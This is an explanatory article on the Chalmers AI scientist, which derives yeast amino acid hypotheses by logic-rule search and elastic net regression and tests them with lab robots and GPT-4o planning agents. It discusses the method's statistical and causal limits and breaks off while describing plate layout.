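# The Chalmers AI scientist and its experiments on brewer's yeast

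## What was reported, and the yeast biology behind it

The Chalmers AI scientist combines software and laboratory robots. It forms hypotheses about yeast, plans and runs experiments to test some of them, and can use the results to form another hypothesis. Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, built the system and described it in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface* in 2026. It generated 1,933 hypotheses. The most common kind links the amount of an amino acid inside a yeast cell to how well the cell grows when exposed to a harmful chemical.

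Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, evaluated nine hypotheses. Eight came from the 1,933, fewer than one in two hundred. The group tested seven of these in a first round of robot experiments and evaluated the other using data from an earlier run. The system derived the remaining hypothesis from the first round's data, and the group then tested it. Growth changed in the predicted direction in three of the nine cases. Extra arginine made caffeine more harmful to the cells, and extra glutamate did the same for spermine, a compound that yeast also makes itself. Extra aminoadipate, which yeast makes on the way to the amino acid lysine, partly protected the cells against formic acid.

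### Authors and dates

The paper has seven authors: Daniel Brunnsåker, Alexander Gower, Prajakta Naval, Erik Bjurström, Filip Kronström, Ievgeniia Tiukova and King. Between them they have posts at Chalmers, the University of Gothenburg, the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the University of Cambridge. Two doctoral theses include the work, Brunnsåker's *Automating Hypothesis Generation and Testing* (2025) and Gower's *Knowledge models and inference frameworks for scientific discovery* (2026). Brunnsåker wrote most of the code and performed the experiments. Gower helped design the framework and the formal vocabulary the system uses to record its hypotheses.

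Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues first released the work as a preprint, *Agentic AI Integrated with Scientific Knowledge* (2025). They submitted the paper to the journal on 12 January 2026 and a revised version on 4 April. Gower dates the acceptance to 8 May, while the journal prints 15 May. The abstract became slightly more modest between the two versions. In the preprint, it ended with the statement that the work "enables a more reliable, machine-driven discovery process"; in the journal, the work "demonstrates the potential" for one.

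The university publicised the study on 30 September 2026 in a staff-written article, Wik (2026), *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*. Press coverage included Evertiq's *Chalmers AI-robot kan forska helt själv* (2026) on 1 October and Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* (2026) on 2 October. The Swedish headline means "Chalmers AI robot can do research entirely by itself", but Brunnsåker and colleagues write in the paper that "the workflow is not fully automated".

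### Yeast and its deletion strains

Wik writes about brewer's yeast and the journal paper about baker's yeast, but both are *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, a single-celled fungus that people have used for thousands of years to raise bread and ferment drinks. Like plants and animals, it is a eukaryote, meaning that its cells have a nucleus. In 1996 it became the first eukaryote to have its genome sequenced. It has about 6,000 genes, grows quickly and cheaply, and tolerates extensive genetic editing.

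Yeast also shares much of its basic machinery with human cells. In *Towards the construction of a virtual yeast*, Qian, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose an AI simulation of the whole yeast cell. They list the cell cycle, DNA repair and the control of metabolism among the processes that evolution has largely conserved, but add that the gene sequences are much less alike and that yeast is not a model for the complexity of a multicellular body. The caffeine result is therefore not a basis for advice about drinking coffee.

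Yeast suits an automated system partly because there are so many possible experiments to run. Brunnsåker calculates that testing every pair of yeast's 6,000 genes would take about 18 million experiments, even under a single set of growth conditions. Yeast is also well documented, which matters for a system that starts from recorded facts. Qian and colleagues count more than 14,500 genome-wide screens of yeast traits, and public databases hold many of the findings in a form that software can search.

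A large part of that record comes from deletion strains. Around the turn of the century, geneticists removed yeast genes one at a time and kept each resulting strain. The collections now cover nearly all the genes that yeast can live without. They have no strains for essential genes, because a cell that loses one dies. Brunnsåker compares the method to learning how a car works, without a manual, by taking out one part at a time and trying to drive. The car won't start if the battery is missing, but it only gets louder without the muffler.

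Some genes matter only under certain conditions, just as a car without a radiator may run well enough on a cool day and fail on a hot one, so biologists grow deletion strains under stress. If a strain grows normally in an ordinary medium but much worse than unmodified yeast when the medium contains lithium, the missing gene must help the cell withstand lithium, directly or indirectly. The databases record this sensitivity to lithium as a phenotype, or observable trait, of the strain.

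Working out a gene's actual job from such a fact is harder, as an example from Brunnsåker shows. The protein from *GAL80* represses the genes for digesting the sugar galactose, and the protein from *GAL3* lifts that repression when galactose is present. Yeast without *GAL3* therefore grows very badly on galactose, which could be mistaken for evidence that *GAL3* helps to digest it. Yeast without *GAL80* grows more or less normally on galactose, and yeast lacking both genes can also grow on it, because there is no repression for *GAL3* to lift.

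The Chalmers group used deletion strains mainly as a source of hypotheses. Its software looked for patterns across 4,678 of them, using measurements of the amino acids inside the cells from an earlier study by Mülleder and colleagues. The new experiments varied the medium rather than the strain. They all used one reference strain, which lacks only *HO*, a gene for switching mating type whose loss is otherwise harmless. Because these cells are close to normal, a pattern could be genuine among the thousands of mutants and still not appear in the experiments.

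### Amino acids, metabolites and the lysine pathway

Metabolites are the small molecules that a cell takes in, converts and uses up, such as sugars, acids, vitamins and the building blocks of larger molecules. They include amino acids, which cells use to store and pass on nitrogen and to make proteins by linking twenty kinds of them into chains.

Many laboratory yeasts have lost the ability to make one amino acid or another, so researchers have to supply it. The reference strain can make all twenty, so Brunnsåker and colleagues could grow it in a minimal medium with glucose for energy, ammonium sulphate for nitrogen and no amino acids. When they added arginine, for example, it was the only amino acid the cells received from outside.

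Adding an amino acid to the medium does not necessarily increase the amount in the cell. The cell may take up little of it, make less of its own, or turn the surplus into something else. The amount present at one moment also does not show how much is passing through, since a small pool can have a large flow. The Chalmers hypotheses concern the amount. The paper acknowledges this as a simplifying assumption.

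Aminoadipate is an amino acid in the chemical sense, though not one of the twenty in proteins. It is an intermediate: yeast makes it from one compound and soon converts it into another. The pathway starts from 2-oxoglutarate, a product of the cell's central energy metabolism, and acetyl-CoA, which supplies two more carbon atoms. With some steps left out, it runs:

2-oxoglutarate + acetyl-CoA → homocitrate → 2-oxoadipate → **aminoadipate** → aminoadipate semialdehyde → saccharopine → lysine

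Fungi build lysine this way, whereas plants and most bacteria use a different route. The pathway uses glutamate twice: one molecule donates the nitrogen-containing group that turns 2-oxoadipate into aminoadipate, and another combines with the semialdehyde to give saccharopine. Yeast also makes glutamate from 2-oxoglutarate, the pathway's starting compound. Glutamate and aminoadipate are therefore closely linked in the cell's chemistry, which matters here because the aminoadipate experiment grew out of one with glutamate. But they are not interchangeable, and a cell given more glutamate will not necessarily accumulate aminoadipate.

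### Growth curves and the area under them

The robots grow yeast in the small wells of a plastic plate. As the cells multiply, the liquid turns cloudy, and an instrument called a plate reader measures its optical density, which is how much light at 600 nanometres fails to get through. The readings plotted against time form a growth curve, which typically stays flat while the cells adjust, climbs steeply, and levels off as the food runs out. In the Chalmers experiments, each culture grew for 20 hours.

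To compare hundreds of curves the group reduced each one to a single number, the area under the growth curve (AUC). The software first subtracts the background, taken as the average of the three nearest wells without cells, and smooths the curve. It then cuts the area into vertical slices, one between each reading and the next, and adds them up by the trapezoidal rule:

AUC ≈ Σ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) × (yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁) / 2

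Here tᵢ is the time of a reading and yᵢ is the smoothed optical density at that time. For readings of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 taken an hour apart, the two slices have areas of 0.2 and 0.5, so the AUC is 0.7. The software also discards wells that look like technical failures because their AUC, final density or total up-and-down movement of the curve is too far from the typical value.

A lower AUC means less growth over the 20 hours. Caffeine alone, for example, reduced AUC by 53.4%. A culture that starts late, one that grows slowly throughout and one that stops early can all have the same AUC, although the biology behind each may be quite different. AUC is therefore adequate for testing whether a supplement makes a stressor more or less harmful, but less useful for finding out how.

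Gower uses the caffeine hypothesis to show how far one has to narrow a general idea before a robot can test it. The general idea is that yeast grows less well in caffeine when the cells contain more arginine. The testable version is that a 20-hour culture with caffeine and arginine, each at 5 millimoles per litre (mM), has a lower AUC than one with the caffeine alone. Because this version is about arginine in the medium rather than in the cells, Gower adds an auxiliary hypothesis that 5 mM of arginine in the medium raises the amount inside the cells.

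The group could not check that auxiliary hypothesis with growth curves, so it used metabolomics, which measures many of a cell's metabolites at once. After the 20 hours, the robots extract the contents of the cells. A mass spectrometer then gives the molecules an electric charge, separates them by their ratio of mass to charge, and measures how much of each there is.

### The closed loop

King's earlier robots, Adam and Eve, also generated and tested hypotheses. The main addition in the 2026 system is a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, which enables it to answer questions, write code or draft a laboratory plan. The group used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to design the experiments. The hypotheses came from a search for logical rules and from a statistical model.

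Wik calls the result a "closed-loop AI laboratory". A research cycle is a closed loop when the results of one experiment determine the next without a person choosing it, so an automated laboratory that works through a fixed list doesn't qualify. The first seven Chalmers experiments were not yet a loop, because the system derived all seven hypotheses from existing data. The loop closed once, when the formic acid data led to the aminoadipate hypothesis and the system tested it.

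People still prepared stock solutions and reference samples, carried plates between some of the machines, and moved scripts and data between computers that had no network connection. Better robotics could take over most of this work. People also reviewed every proposed experiment for safety, which differs from the other tasks because the reviewer can stop an experiment that the system has chosen.

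The cycle begins with software that searches a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast for patterns that groups of deletion strains share. A statistical model links these patterns to higher or lower levels of particular amino acids. Each link is a hypothesis, and the system ranks them by strength. GPT-4o drafts several experimental plans for a hypothesis near the top and selects one. Once a person has approved the plan as safe, GPT-4o translates it into machine-readable instructions. A liquid-handling robot fills the plate with the medium, the stressor and the supplement. Eve, which King first developed for drug discovery, grows the cultures and records their growth, and other robots prepare the cells for the mass spectrometer. Statistical software then estimates whether the supplement changed the effect of the stressor, and whether a different compound, added as a negative control, did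 the same. A second database stores the plan, data and outcome. The system can use these results to form a new hypothesis, as it did with aminoadipate, or to check one already on its list, as it did with the ninth hypothesis.

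## How the system arrived at 1,933 hypotheses

Brunnsåker and colleagues generated the 1,933 hypotheses with the rule search and the statistical model alone, without a large language model. In the abstract of *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, an earlier version of the paper, the hypotheses also come from relational learning, another name for the rule search.

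Any of the hypotheses can therefore be traced back to the measurements and database records behind it. GPT-4o also cannot simply have reproduced them from a biology paper in its training data. But people shaped the outcome by choosing the databases, the facts to keep and the form a rule could take.

### A database of about 60,000 facts

The group downloaded its facts from four public sources on 9 December 2024. The Saccharomyces Genome Database (SGD) records what researchers have observed in yeast strains, including which deletion strains tolerate a chemical better or worse than unmodified yeast. ChEBI (Chemical Entities of Biological Interest) gives each small molecule a standard identifier and sorts it into classes. STITCH lists interactions between proteins and chemicals. Yeast9, a model of yeast metabolism, connects genes to metabolites through the reactions that the genes' enzymes carry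 out.

Combining results from many laboratories only works if the records use the same words. SGD describes phenotypes with a controlled vocabulary called the Ascomycete Phenotype Ontology, which Brunnsåker used heavily in his thesis. A record pairs an observable trait, such as resistance to chemicals, with a qualifier, such as "decreased". The terms form a hierarchy, so software can treat resistance to chemicals as one kind of stress resistance.

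Brunnsåker and colleagues kept only phenotypes that their laboratory could work with, such as resistance to chemicals, sensitivity to the environment and the accumulation of compounds. They also kept only facts from systematic mutant collections. This leaves out a lot of yeast biology, but it makes the strains easier to compare, because a screen of a whole collection puts thousands of strains through the same test. A study of one gene may report a dozen traits for that gene and none for any other.

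The group wrote the remaining facts, about 60,000 of them, in Datalog, a logic programming language. A Datalog fact names a relation and the things that stand in it. For an invented strain that grows poorly in lithium, the entries might be:

```
phenotype(strain_1, decreased_resistance, chemical_1, test_1)
compound(chemical_1, lithium)
condition(test_1, lithium_chloride_0.1_M)
```

The first line connects a strain, a change in resistance, a chemical and a test, and the other two identify the chemical and the test. In Datalog, a new combination of chemical and dose can be added as another fact, whereas a spreadsheet would need a column for every combination. Software can also link facts that share a name.

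Missing facts are harder to handle because the software treats them as false. If the database has no record that a strain has decreased resistance to lithium, the software assumes it doesn't, whether the strain grew normally in lithium or nobody tested it. Brunnsåker lists incomplete background knowledge among the general limits of logic-based methods, and expects weaker results in organisms less studied than yeast.

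### From facts to rules

The next step was to find combinations of facts that recur across strains. For this the group used inductive logic programming (ILP), a branch of machine learning whose output consists of logical rules. Logic programs also underlay Adam, King's first robot scientist. An ILP program starts with background knowledge B and a set of positive examples E⁺, and searches for a hypothesis h, made up of one or more rules, such that

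B ∧ h ⊨ E⁺

Here ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means that the right side follows logically from the left. Suppose B contains the facts that Anna is Bo's mother and Bo is Cleo's parent, and the example is that Anna is Cleo's grandmother. A suitable h would then be the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother.

In the standard definition, as Brunnsåker sets it out, B alone must not guarantee the examples, or the rule would be redundant. The rule must also not contradict B or cover any negative examples. The yeast search was much looser. It treated the deleted genes as positive examples and did not try to separate them from negative ones, so the task was to find patterns that many strains share rather than a rule that defines a category.

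The group ran the search in Aleph (A Learning Engine for Proposing Hypotheses), an ILP system developed by Srinivasan. Within Aleph, the group used a simplified version of WARMR, an algorithm that finds frequent patterns. King had helped apply WARMR to chemical data in 2001.

The facts can combine in far too many ways for the software to try them all. Aleph narrows the search by building a bottom clause, which is the most specific rule that covers a given example. Suppose one strain has three recorded traits: sensitivity to 0.1 M lithium chloride, sensitivity to formic acid and unusual resistance to caffeine. The bottom clause for this strain contains all three conditions, with a variable, A, in place of the strain's name. It covers any strain that meets all three, which may be only the original one.

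The software generalises the clause by dropping conditions or replacing a specific term with a variable. Without the formic acid and caffeine conditions, the clause covers every strain that is sensitive to 0.1 M lithium chloride. Removing the concentration as well extends it to strains sensitive to lithium chloride at any concentration, and then removing the chemical's name extends it to strains sensitive to any chemical.

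The logical basis for this is called inverse entailment. If B and h together guarantee E⁺, then B together with the denial of E⁺ must guarantee the denial of h:

B ∧ ¬E⁺ ⊨ ¬h

The symbol ¬ means "not". The software can therefore start from a known example, work out what follows from B and the denial of that example, and convert the result into the bottom clause. Any acceptable h must be at least as general as this clause, so the software only has to search hypotheses that are.

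WARMR starts with simple, general patterns, counts the strains that each one covers, and adds one condition at a time. When a pattern covers too few strains, the algorithm drops it along with every longer pattern that contains it, because adding a condition can never increase the number of strains covered.

A pattern can count as "frequent" even when few examples contain it. In an earlier study with the same algorithm, *Interpreting protein abundance in Saccharomyces cerevisiae through relational learning* (2024), Brunnsåker, Kronström and colleagues set the minimum at 0.025% of the examples, or one in 4,000. The user also decides which relations may appear in a rule and how they may connect. For the 2026 work, Brunnsåker set these limits so that the rules would resemble hypotheses the laboratory could test.

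The group built the bottom clause from the 25 genes with the most recorded phenotypes. These genes gave the search plenty of material, but the rules could include only chemicals that appear in the records of at least one of them. The search produced 735 rules, which the paper calls logic programs.

### Linking the rules to amino acid levels

At this point a rule describes a group of strains but makes no prediction. The researchers needed a measurement that might differ between the strains a rule covers and the rest, and found one in a dataset from another laboratory. Mülleder, Calvani and colleagues (2016), in *Functional Metabolomics Describes the Yeast Biosynthetic Regulome*, grew 4,913 deletion strains in a minimal medium without amino acids. They collected the cells while they were still multiplying rapidly and measured the free amino acids inside them by mass spectrometry. This gave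 usable profiles of 19 amino acids for 4,678 strains. They left out cysteine because it oxidises too quickly.

About a third of the deletions, 1,519, had a significant effect on the amino acid profile. Arginine varied most between strains, with a standard deviation of 34% of its average, compared with 6% for valine and isoleucine. Mülleder and colleagues found only weak correlations, all below 0.15, between growth rate and the level of any single amino acid. Stronger correlations might have been a problem for the Chalmers hypotheses, since slow growth could both alter a strain's amino acids and make the strain look sensitive to chemicals.

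The Chalmers group turned each rule into a column of a table with 4,678 rows, one for each strain. The column has a 1 for each strain the rule covers and a 0 for the others. If two rules cover exactly the same strains, their columns are identical and no statistical method can tell them apart. In such cases the group kept the most detailed rule, using a vocabulary in which each term had a score. Of the 735 rules, 390 mapped uniquely to strains in the dataset.

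The extra detail may not be meaningful. If every record of lithium sensitivity came from a test at 0.1 M, a rule that included the concentration would cover the same strains as one that left it out. The software would prefer the more detailed rule, even though the data would contain no evidence that the dose matters.

For each amino acid, a linear model then predicts the level in strain j from the strain's row of ones and zeros:

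ŷⱼ = β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢxᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the entry for rule i, βᵢ is its coefficient and β₀ is a constant. If there were only one rule, its coefficient in an ordinary regression would be the average for the strains it covers minus the average for the rest. If those averages were 8 and 10 units of arginine, the coefficient would be −2. With 390 rules, each coefficient is the difference associated with its rule when all the other columns stay the same.

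Ordinary regression chooses the coefficients that make the squared errors as small as possible. It would give almost every rule a coefficient other than zero, if only by fitting noise. The group instead used elastic net regression, which adds a penalty for large coefficients. In its usual form, it minimises

(1/2n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² + λ [α Σᵢ |βᵢ| + ½(1 − α) Σᵢ βᵢ²]

where n is the number of strains and yⱼ is the measured level in strain j. The setting λ determines how heavy the penalty is, and α, between 0 and 1, divides it between the absolute values of the coefficients and their squares.

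The absolute values are what produce zeros. Moving a coefficient from 0 to 0.01 raises this part of the penalty by 0.01 × λα, even if the predictions barely improve. The squared part hardly changes at that size. A coefficient therefore leaves zero only if the errors fall faster than the penalty rises. For a single column, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the exact solution is

β = sign(z) × max(|z| − λα, 0) / (1 + λ(1 − α))

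where z is the coefficient that ordinary regression would give. With λ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a z of 0.8 shrinks to 0.5, while a z of 0.15 becomes exactly 0.

The squared part of the penalty helps when rules overlap. If two columns are nearly the same, a penalty on absolute values alone tends to keep one and drop the other, more or less arbitrarily. The penalty on squares is smaller when the two columns share the effect, so both tend to stay in the model.

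Brunnsåker and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation. They divided the strains into ten parts and fitted the model ten times, each time holding back a different part to check the predictions. They averaged the ten sets of coefficients, removed the rules whose coefficient was zero, and rescaled the coefficients so that the largest had a size of 1. They also dropped any amino acid with a negative cross-validated R², where

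R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

and ȳ is the average level. A perfect model has an R² of 1. A negative value means that the model predicted the held-back strains worse than a guess of the average would have done. This is a low bar, because an amino acid would pass even if the rules explained only 1% of its variation.

The 2024 study used rules of this kind to predict the amounts of 2,292 proteins in about 4,600 deletion strains. The model was an ensemble of decision trees, which can be more accurate than a linear model but does not give each rule a single coefficient. For most proteins, the predictions were only slightly better than using the protein's average amount. The best R² was 0.335, for Ilv2, an enzyme that helps make valine and isoleucine. Many of the most useful rules described poor growth or abnormal amino acid levels.

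For that study, Brunnsåker and colleagues removed all records of resistance to chemicals, because such traits depend on the dose. In 2026 the same kind of record became the main source of hypotheses. Some of the new rules, such as the lithium rule, include a dose, but others, such as the caffeine rule, cover strains with increased resistance at any concentration.

### What the number 1,933 counts

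Sixteen amino acids remained: alanine, arginine, asparagine, aspartate, glutamate, glutamine, histidine, isoleucine, leucine, lysine, methionine, proline, serine, threonine, tyrosine and valine. Mülleder and colleagues had also measured glycine, phenylalanine and tryptophan, which presumably failed the R² test.

Each hypothesis in the count is a rule paired with an amino acid for which the rule has a nonzero coefficient. There are 390 × 16 = 6,240 possible pairs, and the elastic net kept 1,933 of them, or 31%. On average, there are about 121 hypotheses per amino acid and about five amino acids per rule.

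The paper describes these as "independent hypotheses", which is hard to accept because a typical rule appears in five of them. For example, one rule covers strains with decreased resistance to formic acid. It has positive coefficients for glutamate and proline, so it accounts for two of the 1,933 hypotheses, both of which are among the nine that the group evaluated. Any peculiarity of those strains, or error in the formic acid records, would affect both.

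Brunnsåker's thesis includes a grid of pie charts showing the overlap in rules for every pair of amino acids. Each chart shows the share of one amino acid's rules that also have a coefficient for the other, split by whether the two coefficients have the same sign. The share depends on which amino acid's rules are used as the total. If one amino acid had 200 rules and another had 50, with 40 in common, the overlap would be 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Where the signs differ, the same strains have more of one amino acid and less of the other, and the two supplements should have opposite effects on growth.

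Some overlap comes from the biology. Mülleder and colleagues found that arginine, lysine and histidine tend to rise and fall together across the deletion strains, and noted that the cell stores all three mainly in the vacuole. A rule that picks out strains low in arginine is therefore likely to pick out strains low in lysine too. Glutamine and glutamate also vary together.

The method also creates overlap. The group merged rules only if they covered exactly the same strains, so two rules that differed by a single strain stayed separate. Because the elastic net tends to keep near-duplicates together, such a pair can easily count as two hypotheses for the same amino acid.

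A hypothesis needs little support to be on the list. Each coefficient is averaged over ten fits, so one nonzero fit is enough to make it nonzero, and the group did not test the coefficients for statistical significance at this stage. The 1,933 hypotheses are a ranked list of candidates, and most of the useful information is in the ranking. The list includes more than one type of hypothesis, but the group tested only the most common type, in which the rule is about a stressor and the laboratory can add the amino acid as a supplement.

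### From records to a testable sentence: lithium and arginine

The lithium hypothesis shows the whole sequence. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is:

```
covers(A) if
    phenotype(A, decreased_resistance, B, C)
    and compound(B, lithium)
    and condition(C, lithium_chloride_0.1_M)
```

A stands for a strain, B for a chemical and C for the conditions of a test. The rule covers a strain if the database lists it as having decreased resistance to lithium when treated with 0.1 M lithium chloride. The rule contains nothing about arginine.

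The software gives each of the 4,678 strains a 1 or a 0 according to this rule and includes the resulting column in the regression for arginine with the other 389. Its coefficient is negative, which means that strains sensitive to 0.1 M lithium chloride tend to contain less arginine than the rest of the model predicts.

This description of existing data becomes a hypothesis if the shortage of arginine is assumed to contribute to the sensitivity. Brunnsåker and colleagues write the link as "less arginine implies less resistance to lithium". The robots can add arginine to a culture but cannot easily remove it from a cell, so the group tested whether more arginine means more resistance. The prediction was that yeast in 0.1 M lithium chloride would grow better when the medium also contained arginine. In the experiment, the extra arginine made little difference.

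The direction of each prediction follows from the phenotype in the rule and the sign of the coefficient:

| Strains that the rule covers | Coefficient | Predicted effect of adding the amino acid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less resistant | Negative | Protects the cells | Arginine with lithium |
| Less resistant | Positive | Makes the stressor more harmful | Glutamate with spermine |
| More resistant | Negative | Makes the stressor more harmful | Arginine with caffeine |
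| More resistant | Positive | Protects the cells | Proline with lactic acid |

The main advantage of a linear model here is that each coefficient has one sign, which gives a direction that an experiment can contradict.

### Why a link across mutants may not predict the effect of a supplement

The regression estimates how much arginine a strain contains, given that it is sensitive to lithium, whereas the experiment tests how adding arginine affects lithium resistance in cells whose genes, apart from *HO*, are intact. Brunnsåker warns in his thesis that a feature can reliably predict an outcome without helping to cause it, and the 2024 study includes a similar warning about reading causes into its models.

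A shared cause is enough to produce the link. Mülleder and colleagues found some of the strongest changes in amino acids among strains with faulty transport inside the cell, including transport to the vacuole, where yeast stores arginine. Suppose that such a fault also makes cells sensitive to lithium. With d = 1 for strains that have the fault and d = 0 for those that don't, an invented example would be:

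arginine = 10 − 4d
growth in lithium = 0.8 − 0.5d

The faulty strains have 6 units of arginine and a growth of 0.3, and the others have 10 units and a growth of 0.8, so arginine perfectly predicts growth in lithium across the strains. But arginine does not appear in the second equation, so adding it would not change growth. Deletion strains can also acquire further mutations that compensate for the missing gene, as Mülleder and colleagues point out. These mutations could affect the amino acids or the resistance.

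The hypotheses also concern the level of an amino acid rather than its flux, the flow through the cell's reactions. A level can rise because the cell gains more of the amino acid or because it uses less. Strains without *SAM1* or *SAM2*, for example, accumulate methionine because they lack one of the enzymes that convert it into another compound. Unmodified yeast might also contain more methionine after a researcher adds it to the medium, but its intact enzymes could convert more of it than usual. If the strains resist a chemical because they convert less methionine, the supplement could have no effect on resistance, or the opposite effect.

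Brunnsåker and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume a linear relationship. For columns of ones and zeros, this means the rules' effects add up. If one rule is associated with 2 units less arginine and another with 3 less, the model predicts 5 less for a strain that both rules cover, even if the two effects have the same origin and do not accumulate. A rule with several conditions can capture some combinations by itself. In the 2024 study, one rule combined abnormal telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes, with a decreased accumulation of hydrogen ions. This rule helped predict the amount of the protein His4 in some strains, whereas either condition alone had almost no predictive power.

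The experiments also rely on another kind of linearity, because they use the same coefficient for shortages and surpluses. Even if a shortage of arginine does make mutants sensitive to lithium, a surplus may not make a normal cell more resistant than usual, because the cell may already have all the arginine it can use.

The two data sets also come from different conditions. Mülleder and colleagues measured amino acids in cells without a stressor, while the resistance records come from cells exposed to one. Mülleder and colleagues also note that many yeast experiments have used media that already contain amino acids, which makes much of the cell's own production unnecessary. A strain could have normal arginine levels in an ordinary medium and lose its arginine as soon as lithium is present, and the regression could not detect this.

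## From a hypothesis to a measured result

The system begins its laboratory work with the top-ranked hypotheses. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that it selects the hypothesis with the largest weight for each amino acid. The first seven experiments don't quite match that description, because they cover only five of the sixteen amino acids, and arginine and glutamate each appear twice.

A selected hypothesis is still only a logical rule with a direction. Before the robots can test it, it needs doses, a control and instructions they can follow, and its meaning may also have to change.

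### Fitting the hypothesis to the robots

As Gower explains, the group designed the system around its laboratory hardware, the least flexible part. The group first worked out which experiments the hardware could perform, then limited the rule search to hypotheses that those experiments could address. *Automated Generative Experimental Design via Relational Learning-Guided Large Language Models*, a conference poster by Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, applies the same principle to the later steps, where the available hardware limits the design of an experiment and the control software determines the format of the instructions.

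Because the robots can only add amino acids, the system tested some hypotheses in reverse. The regression had linked low arginine to high caffeine resistance, so the direct test would have been to lower the arginine and look for better growth. The group told the planning software to use only increases, so the system instead tested whether more arginine makes yeast less resistant to caffeine. It also reversed the hypotheses about glutamine and acetic acid, and about arginine and lithium.

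A surplus does not necessarily have the opposite effect of a shortage, so a hypothesis about a shortage may still be true if a reversed test, which uses a surplus, fails. If the test succeeds, it shows the effect of a surplus but leaves the effect of a shortage untested.

Every test also rests on a second claim, the auxiliary hypothesis that adding the amino acid to the medium raises its level in the cells. The growth result therefore has to be read alongside the measurement inside the cells:

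| Growth changes as predicted | Level in the cells rises | Consequence for the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The result supports it |
| Yes | No | The supplement probably acts in some other way |
| No | Yes | The result counts against it |
| No | No | The experiment has not tested it |

The word "implies" in the hypotheses also needs a practical meaning. Brunnsåker and colleagues interpret "A implies B" as a claim about intervention, in which bringing about A leads to B and leaving A out does not. An optional further condition is that a different intervention, the negative control, does not produce B. Gower's thesis gives a looser reading, in which B follows at some later time whenever A occurs. That would also be true of two events with a common cause, so only the stricter reading calls for an experiment.

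### Three jobs for GPT-4o

The group gave GPT-4o three separate jobs and calls the model in each job an agent. All three agents used the version OpenAI dated 6 August 2024. Gower reports that the system became more reliable when the group divided the work this way.

The first agent uses GPT-4o to explain the hypothesis in detail and draft a basic plan for testing it. Its prompt combines the hypothesis with a standard set of background information, laboratory protocols and constraints, using templates from the group's GenExp code repository.

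The explanation can include a possible mechanism. An example in Gower's thesis, apparently in GPT-4o's wording, says that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better "due to altered metabolic pathways that enhance stress response mechanisms". This would fit almost any amino acid and any stressor, and it is hard to think of an experiment that could contradict it. Brunnsåker and colleagues made little use of the suggested mechanisms, although they think the idea of generating them is worth pursuing.

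The software then has GPT-4o write several versions of the plan from the same information. A second agent picks the best one based on its relevance to yeast physiology, its safety and how closely it follows the information in the prompt. A language model's output varies between runs, so this step can remove a poor draft. It is less likely to catch a mistake that GPT-4o makes consistently, because the same model writes and evaluates the drafts.

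A person reviews the chosen plan for safety. The third agent then translates it from English into JSON, a text format in which software can look up each value by name. For the caffeine experiment, with the doses that Brunnsåker gives in his thesis, the core of such a file might look like this:

```
{
  "stressor":         {"name": "caffeine",   "mM": 5},
  "supplement":       {"name": "L-arginine", "mM": [0.1, 5]},
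  "negative_control": {"name": "L-alanine",  "mM": 5},
  "hours": 20
}
```

The software checks the file against the hypothesis and the original constraints. If any check fails, GPT-4o rewrites the file, up to three times. The checks also matter for safety because the reviewer approves the English plan before GPT-4o translates it, so a translation error, such as changing 10 mM to 100 mM, would occur after approval.

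GPT-4o mainly had to choose the doses. The hypothesis determines the stressor and the supplement, the regression narrows down the control, and the group set the growth time to 20 hours for every experiment. For some rules, such as the lithium one, even the dose of the stressor comes from the database. A poor choice of dose can still ruin an experiment. Too little stressor causes no harm for the supplement to relieve, and too much may kill the cells regardless of what else the medium contains.

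Gower worries less than Brunnsåker about the language model's errors. Gower argues that an invented fact does no particular harm if it leads to a hypothesis, since the experiment will show whether the hypothesis is right. Brunnsåker warns that a language model may misread its context or propose an experiment that is correctly written but cannot work, and concludes that its output needs careful checking, often by a person. Gower's argument is sound for hypotheses, but in this system the hypotheses came from the rule search and the regression, not the language model. The argument is weaker for experimental plans, because a flawed experiment can give a wrong result for a good hypothesis.

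During testing, the agents had some trouble with hypotheses that combined several conditions, confusing the direction of the prediction and misreading which conditions had to apply together. Newer models may well do better, as the version of GPT-4o the group used was 21 months old when the journal accepted the paper. Brunnsåker and colleagues also write that programs with fixed rules could have done some of GPT-4o's work, but would have taken more time and expertise to develop.

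### Choosing a negative control

Yeast can use many amino acids as nutrients, so adding one may change growth for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Each experiment therefore includes a second amino acid as a negative control. If both amino acids have the same effect on stressed cells, the effect is not specific to the one being tested.

The software chooses the control from the amino acids whose coefficient for the rule is zero. A typical rule has nonzero coefficients for about five of the sixteen amino acids, which leaves about eleven candidates. Alanine was the control in five of the first seven experiments. Leucine was the control for glutamine with acetic acid, and valine for lysine with sucrose.

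A zero coefficient means that the rule did not help predict the level of that amino acid across the deletion strains, after allowing for the other rules. It is a weak reason to expect no effect when a robot adds the amino acid to a stressed culture, which the coefficient does not measure. In at least six of the first seven experiments, the control amino acid significantly changed the effect of the stressor. These controls can therefore show whether two amino acids act differently, but they are poor substitutes for an inert substance.

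Even at equal concentrations, the two additions also differ in nitrogen content, because an arginine molecule contains four nitrogen atoms and an alanine molecule only one. This difference matters less because the ammonium sulphate in the medium already supplies nitrogen, but yeast may still prefer one source to another.

The aminoadipate experiment departed from the usual procedure by using proline as its control, although the regression had already linked proline to formic acid sensitivity. The proline cultures later supplied the data for evaluating that hypothesized link.

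### From plate layout to growth curve

Each hypothesis had its own plate. The caffeine plate contained cultures with no supplement, with 0.1 mM arginine, with 5 mM arginine and with 5 mM alanine. The robots grew each of these with and without 5 mM caffeine, making eight conditions. The cultures without caffeine were necessary because arginine or alanine might affect growth even without a stressor.

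A program called PLAID assigns the conditions to wells. A well's position can affect growth, for example because wells near the edge of a plate tend to lose more water. If all the arginine cultures were in one corner, nobody could separate the effect of arginine from the effect of the corner, so a good layout spreads these cultures across the plate.

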